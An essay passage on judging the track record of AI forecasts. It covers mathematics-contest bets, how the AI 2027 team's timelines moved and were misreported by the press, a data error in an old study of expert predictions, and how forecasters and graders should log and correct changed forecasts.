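Christiano made a second forecast that turned out better. He gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the four contests, and wrote a rule in advance for identifying that problem. Under that rule, the hardest problem in 2025 was problem 6, which the AI systems failed to solve. If he had made only this forecast, he would have a nearly perfect score and a reputation for judging AI's limits well.

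Yudkowsky has bet money on one other dated forecast. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid in advance because Yudkowsky could not collect after an extinction. The bet is not a good measure of Yudkowsky's beliefs, because he also gets the use of the money for about 13 years.

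Forecasters can also overestimate the pace of AI progress and then underestimate it within a year or so. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled finding reasonably good arguments that AI might have a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached only 2 hours and 17 minutes. In 2025 he predicted that time horizons would double about every 170 days for the next two years and reach two weeks of work around the start of 2028. METR's latest doubling time is about 110 days. If that pace continued from a time horizon of 27 hours, models would reach two 40-hour weeks around May 2027.

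jessicata's own forecast was too slow as well. In 2023 she gave a word puzzle that language models couldn't do, which asked for twenty words with a particular pattern of repetitions. She wouldn't have been surprised if a model solved that exact puzzle by 2025, but thought that something similar and easy for people would still defeat it. She later marked this false and said that she had underestimated progress, especially from models that reason step by step. Most of the other forecasts for 2025 on her list expected too much, but as she points out, people who make bold forecasts about next year tend to be those who expect a lot to happen.

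### A few cases per person

| Forecast | Direction | Date | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, radiologists | Right for reading scans, wrong for jobs | Too early | Treated one task as the whole job |
| Musk, smarter than any human | Right | Too early | "Smarter" undefined |
| Amodei, 90% of code | Right | Too early | Whose code undefined |
| Legg, proto-AGI | Right | Too early | Fairly clear |
| *AI 2027*, test scores for 2025 | Right | Too early | Clear |
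| Kokotajlo, Diplomacy | Right | Too late | Fairly clear |
| Cotra, revenue in 2025 | Right | Too low for the date | Clear, but from a wrong starting value |
| Christiano and Yudkowsky, IMO gold | Right that it was possible | Too sceptical about 2025 | Clear |

Almost everyone in the table expected AI to improve, and it did, so nearly any of them could defend a prediction as "wrong about the timing but not the direction". Forecasters therefore earn little credit for getting the direction right unless they disagreed about it, as Hinton and the hospitals did about the number of radiologists.

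Hinton's and Amodei's forecasts, the two about changes in work spreading through an industry, were among those that proved too early. Rodney Brooks based his predictions on the idea that people underestimate how long such changes take to spread. A program needs to win a gold medal in mathematics only once for a forecast to come true, and no organisation has to buy it, insure it or reorganise around it. This difference could explain why forecasts about mathematics were too late and those about jobs were too early. But these forecasts are in the table because they are well known, and Hinton's is well known largely because it failed, so the pattern needs testing on forecasts collected before their outcomes were known.

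There is even less evidence about any one person. If someone has missed two predictions out of two, and we began with no idea how often they would be right, their long-run hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 71%. Musk's two forecasts provide less evidence than two independent ones would, because both came from the same belief about how close superintelligence was. Hinton's mistake about radiologists is also poor evidence about his views on AI in general. He worked on neural networks for decades while most of the field thought they would fail, but nobody scored him for that because he had set no date.

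Most of these speakers gave no probability either. "Completely obvious" suggests that Hinton was nearly certain, in which case one miss matters a lot. Musk's "probably" could mean 55%, which would make his first miss unremarkable. Cotra, by contrast, gave about 80% confidence to each of her ten forecasts for 2026, so she expects to get eight right. Five are tasks that she thinks AI will be able to do by the end of the year, and five are tasks that she thinks it won't. Ten forecasts are still a small sample. If they were independent, someone who was really right only 60% of the time would get at least eight right about 17% of the time.

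## How misreports, changed forecasts and faulty records are corrected

A forecast with clear terms and a careful grader can still be recorded wrongly. Reporters may misstate it, forecasters may revise it, and people who compile the records sometimes misread their own data.

### The press and *AI 2027*

In early January 2026, the Guardian and several other outlets reported that *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had pushed back his estimate of when AI might destroy humanity. His team at the AI Futures Project listed the outlets' mistakes that month in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

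| Mistake | Where the team found it |
|---|---|
| Implying that the authors had been confident about 2027 | Guardian, Inc, Daily Mirror |
| Comparing their old most likely year with their new model's output | Guardian, Independent, Washington Post, Daily Mirror |
| Comparing their old most likely year with Kokotajlo's new median | Washington Post |
| Treating Eli Lifland's settings for the model as Kokotajlo's view | Guardian, Independent, Washington Post, Daily Mirror |

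Inc overstated the authors' confidence the most. A blog's copy of its article, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), opens by claiming that Kokotajlo "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". In the AI 2027 scenario, AI takes all of 2027 to get from automated coding to superintelligence, and in one of the two endings people slow the race down. Scott Alexander, a co-author, had called it an "80th percentile fast scenario" in *Introducing AI 2027*, meaning he saw about one chance in five that AI would advance at least that fast.

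Comparing a forecaster's most likely year with their median year can make a forecast seem to have moved later when it hasn't changed. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2028, because the total doesn't reach 50% until the end of that year. A reporter who quotes 2027 from one interview and 2028 from the next will wrongly report a one-year delay.

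When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028. In January 2026 it was December 2030, a shift of about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. Inc reported that he now expected superintelligence in 2034, seven years after the date in the scenario's title.

The 2034 figure probably came from the team's website, which showed the output of its new forecasting model. The default settings were Lifland's until after the articles appeared, and his median for AGI was about four years later than Kokotajlo's. The page did explain whose settings they were.

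The website's date was the model's output with every input set to its middle value, so it wasn't a median either. That output can be quite different from the median. Suppose two stages of research each have a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking five. The middle value for each stage is one year, so the model gives a total of two years. But both stages take one year only 36% of the time, and otherwise the total is at least six years, so the median is six years.

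The team accepts part of the blame because it hadn't prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely year. It has since changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's settings. The reporters' mistakes are more excusable than the list suggests, because Kokotajlo's median was 2027 from December 2022 until January 2025, and he moved it to 2028 only about two months before publication. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. The articles were also right that his expectations had moved later.

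It isn't clear whether any of the outlets amended its article. In June 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, whose headline nearly matches the Guardian's, still said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The trade publication TechCentral.ie had picked up the story by 7 January, in *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026). Few readers of these articles are likely to see a correction on the team's own blog. Kokotajlo and colleagues had added a clarifying note to the scenario in November, before the articles came out, but it didn't prevent them. Still, anyone can read the team's reply, whereas Marvin Minsky's rebuttal of the *Life* article seems to have disappeared.

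### How the team's dates moved

Three months after the newspapers reported a delay, the team started moving its dates earlier. In the table, AGI means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | The team's first model, with an allowance for its mistakes (Lifland) |
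| July 2025 | No new date | 2033 | Corrections to that model, and evidence that AI tools slowed programmers down |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | No new date | A conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than in the scenario (Kokotajlo); early results from a new model (Lifland) |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model, with adjustments |
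| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in AI coding |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Two new ways of estimating the date |
| November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 across the team | 35–65% before 2028 across the team | METR's report on Anthropic |

The April 2026 dates are approximate, because AI Futures Project said only that these medians had moved about a year and a half earlier.

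The largest change came in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings. They then made several new estimates of when AI could replace the best human researchers. Most extended a recent trend, such as the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, and they gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

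For another estimate, Lifland and colleagues reused the old model but kept only the simulation runs that matched METR's figure. Half of those runs reached the milestone by February 2027. This date deserves less trust than the others because it comes from a small fraction of the runs of a model that the team agrees was wrong, and the team couldn't say with much confidence why. The date also moved later when the team added a requirement that the runs match a smaller speed-up in May 2026.

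Keeping only the latest forecast would hide most of this history. A 50% chance of AGI before 2028, the middle of the team's range, means a median at the end of 2027. If that is roughly Kokotajlo's position, his forecast is now within a year of what it was in April 2025. Someone who saw only those two entries would think he had hardly changed his mind, but he moved his date more than two years later and then moved it earlier again. Someone who found only the January articles would think he still expected AGI in the 2030s.

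Each entry also has to state which event the forecast is for, because the team has forecast several. In April 2025, Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder" was 2030. A year later, Lifland's median for an "automated coder" was the middle of 2030. An automated coder is somewhat less capable than a superhuman coder, so the matching dates mean that Lifland's expectations had moved slightly later.

The team hasn't always announced its changes. In 2025 an outside critic noticed a new version of the published timelines forecast, and one member apologised for quietly updating it.

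### Telling an update from an escape

Inc wrote that the *AI 2027* team was "going back on their predictions". Forecasters can move a date to avoid an embarrassing miss, but Kokotajlo moved his while the scenario's year was still ahead and nothing forced him to, which counts against that explanation. Geoffrey Hinton, by contrast, clarified his advice about radiologists almost nine years after giving it, when he told the New York Times that he had meant only image analysis. By then, everyone could see how the advice had turned out.

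Outsiders can also check whether the stated evidence is enough to explain the new date. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. He reasoned in part that METR's time horizons were doubling every four months rather than every five and a half. Outsiders can compare that rate with METR's data.

But he also lowered the time horizon that he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new pace. On this simple calculation, roughly a third of the change came from his lower requirement rather than from faster progress. Lowering the requirement was a judgement that may be a good one, but outsiders can't check it in the same way.

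In August 2026 AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government stepping in to slow it down. Until then the documentation had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, while some team members were explicitly assuming there would be none. Like Rodney Brooks when he loosened his definition of a driverless taxi, the team was open about the change. The new terms are clearer, but if a company or government slows development in 2027 and the forecast fails, the team can say that its condition wasn't met. It would help if the team settled now how large a slowdown would count.

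The team has moved its dates in both directions, as it reminded readers in April, whereas people who revise only to avoid being proved wrong keep moving their dates later. But Kokotajlo's date moved later four times in a row between February 2025 and January 2026, and then the team's dates moved earlier three times in a row. A forecaster who takes in evidence promptly shouldn't be able to guess the direction of the next revision, because anyone who expects to move later next month should move now. If each of the seven moves had been equally likely to go either way, the direction would have changed at most once about 11% of the time. The runs are therefore a mild sign that the team reacts too slowly to evidence.

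Mowshowitz, who made the same complaint about that autumn's forecasts in general, also worries that some people have now overreacted.

When someone revises a forecast, the old one still counts, so a grader has to decide how to score both. One fair method is to score the forecast that stood on each day and average the results. Suppose someone gives an event a 40% chance for a year, then 10% for a year, then 50% for a year, after which it happens. The yearly Brier scores are 0.36, 0.81 and 0.25, which average 0.47. Scoring only the final forecast would give 0.25 and leave out the year in which the forecaster was badly wrong.

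*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel also changed its date for superhuman AI that autumn, from 2031 to about 2028. To grade the change, a recorder would also need to know whether both dates are medians, whether the definition of superhuman AI stayed the same, and what evidence changed the group's mind. The article's headline says that superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year". The word "may" keeps this accurate, but a reader who remembers only the year could, in 2028, accuse Sentinel of missing a deadline it never set, which is the mistake the newspapers made with *AI 2027*.

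The Forecasting Research Institute has a simpler way to track changes of view. In spring 2026 it asked its LEAP panel a question it had first asked in summer 2025. If the wording stays the same, a different result must come from people changing their minds or from different people answering.

### The column that wasn't about experts

Sometimes the forecasts are recorded correctly but the analyst makes a mistake. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' predictions about AI looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that their published data contained no information on who was an expert.

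The spreadsheet had eight columns for how each person had reached a prediction, such as by a causal model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority". Grace concluded that Armstrong and Sotala had misread the "expert authority" column as a list of experts. That column included 62 predictions and left out 33, which match the numbers of experts and non-experts in their paper. Sotala had suggested this explanation, and he and Armstrong agreed that the finding rested on an error.

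"Expert authority" seems to have meant that the prediction relied on an expert's intuition, whether the expert made the prediction or was cited by a non-expert. An expert who used a model or an argument instead would therefore have counted as a non-expert. This happened to the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel, while Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey, counted as an expert.

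Five people, including I.J. Good, Rodney Brooks and Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups because the data contained several of their predictions. This overlap would tend to make the two groups' predictions similar, but AI Impacts notes that the repeated entries made up only a little over 10% of the data, so they weren't the main problem. Grace found about ten obviously doubtful labels among the 95 predictions. The labels were therefore related to expertise, but not closely enough to support a conclusion about experts.

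Armstrong supplied a new analysis that sorted people by what they did. The table shows how far ahead each group's predictions were.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All predictions | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers expected human-level AI much sooner than people with no connection to the field, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The new figures don't show that experts are more accurate, because earlier dates aren't necessarily closer to the truth. AI Impacts also hasn't repeated the original comparison, because it didn't have time to classify everyone as an expert or a non-expert.

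The same column also affects Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts favour dates 16 to 25 years ahead, which actually describes predictions that relied on expert authority. Armstrong's new figures still show a tendency to choose dates 10 to 25 years away in every group except "everyone else".

Nobody published the correction for about four years. When a reader asked Grace how she had noticed the error, she didn't remember exactly. She had used the data for other projects, and guessed that she had looked for a column identifying experts and not found one. People outside the project could check this only because Armstrong and Sotala had shared the spreadsheet.

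The old claim that expert predictions are "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions" still appears in the abstract of a copy of Armstrong and Sotala's paper on Open Philanthropy's website. A note below the abstract that this version "contains minor changes" could lead a reader to think that any known mistakes have been fixed. At least one social-media user has since quoted the abstract as evidence that AI experts have consistently poor track records.

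### Two changed verdicts

A small correction can affect a forecast survey's score. In March 2023, soon after publishing the results of grading the 2016 survey, Levermore changed the verdicts on two of the 32 tasks in response to a comment by Scott Alexander.

One task was to beat the best human players at the video game StarCraft at least half the time. An AI system had beaten professionals, but it won only two-thirds of its games against one of the very best players, Serral, even though he played under heavy restrictions. Levermore decided that "the best" should mean the very best and changed the verdict from success to failure. The other task was to explain the moves a machine makes in a game, and Levermore changed that verdict from failure to success.

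The number of successes stayed at ten, but the experts' Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.19 to 0.21. The StarCraft verdict did not affect the score, because Levermore had counted the experts' forecast for that task as 50%, which scores the same either way. The forecast for explaining moves counted as 10%, so its score rose from 0.01 to 0.81. That increase of 0.80, divided among 32 tasks, adds 0.025 to the average.

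The verdict that changed the score also had the weaker evidence. Levermore played Scrabble against ChatGPT and found that it explained its moves well. Levermore then asked it to imagine watching another program play the video game Montezuma's Revenge and summarise what it had imagined. Levermore was "just about convinced", but the second test shows only that ChatGPT can write a plausible description, not that it can explain a game that was actually played.

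A dated note at the top of the post names both tasks and gives the old and new scores. But Levermore had also published the post on other websites, and the version that still gives 0.19 is probably one of those copies.

### Corrections that readers can find

A good correction is dated, appears next to the mistake, keeps the old wording and gives a reason. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) give a one-sentence example in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. A note dated July 2026, directly below their February estimate of 65% of the scenario's pace, says that more data had come in and that the figure was closer to 75%. The original figure is still there, so readers can see both the earlier estimate and why it changed.

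In the project's August review, the team put the pace at 70–90% but also dropped the scenario's mid-2025 predictions about test scores and its late-2025 predictions about computing power. Some of the apparent rise since February may come from this change. Readers can allow for it because the team listed the predictions it had removed.

AI Impacts explained the error about experts thoroughly on its own website, so people who open the paper elsewhere won't see the correction unless they search for it. Anyone who hosts a copy could fix this by adding a line to the first page that links to the correction.

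Sometimes an outside archive is needed to preserve the original wording. When Todd reviewed his March 2025 forecasts in October 2026, he linked to a saved copy of the original article, so readers can compare it with his review. The copy was saved on 15 February 2026, eleven months after publication, so it can't show whether the article was edited before then.

Informal statements can also be corrected well. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's April update, one commenter placed their own forecasts between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. They later added that this wasn't accurate, because after thinking more carefully they were close to Lifland on both milestones. They left the original statement above the correction.

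A log of changing forecasts can be equally simple. An entry for Kokotajlo's forecast of January 2026 might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Forecast | AGI by December 2030 |
| Type of date | Median |
| Event | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Condition | Unclear; the team didn't settle whether to allow for slowdowns until August 2026 |
| Replaces | "Around 2030", from November 2025 |
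| Reason | See the announcement of the team's new model |
| Replaced by | About mid-2029, from April 2026 |

Reporters could have seen from the "type of date" field that this forecast shouldn't be compared with the year in the scenario's title. The "condition" field matters if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030 and somebody has slowed its development. A grader would then have to admit that the January forecast left open whether that counts as a miss, instead of applying the rule the team adopted seven months later.
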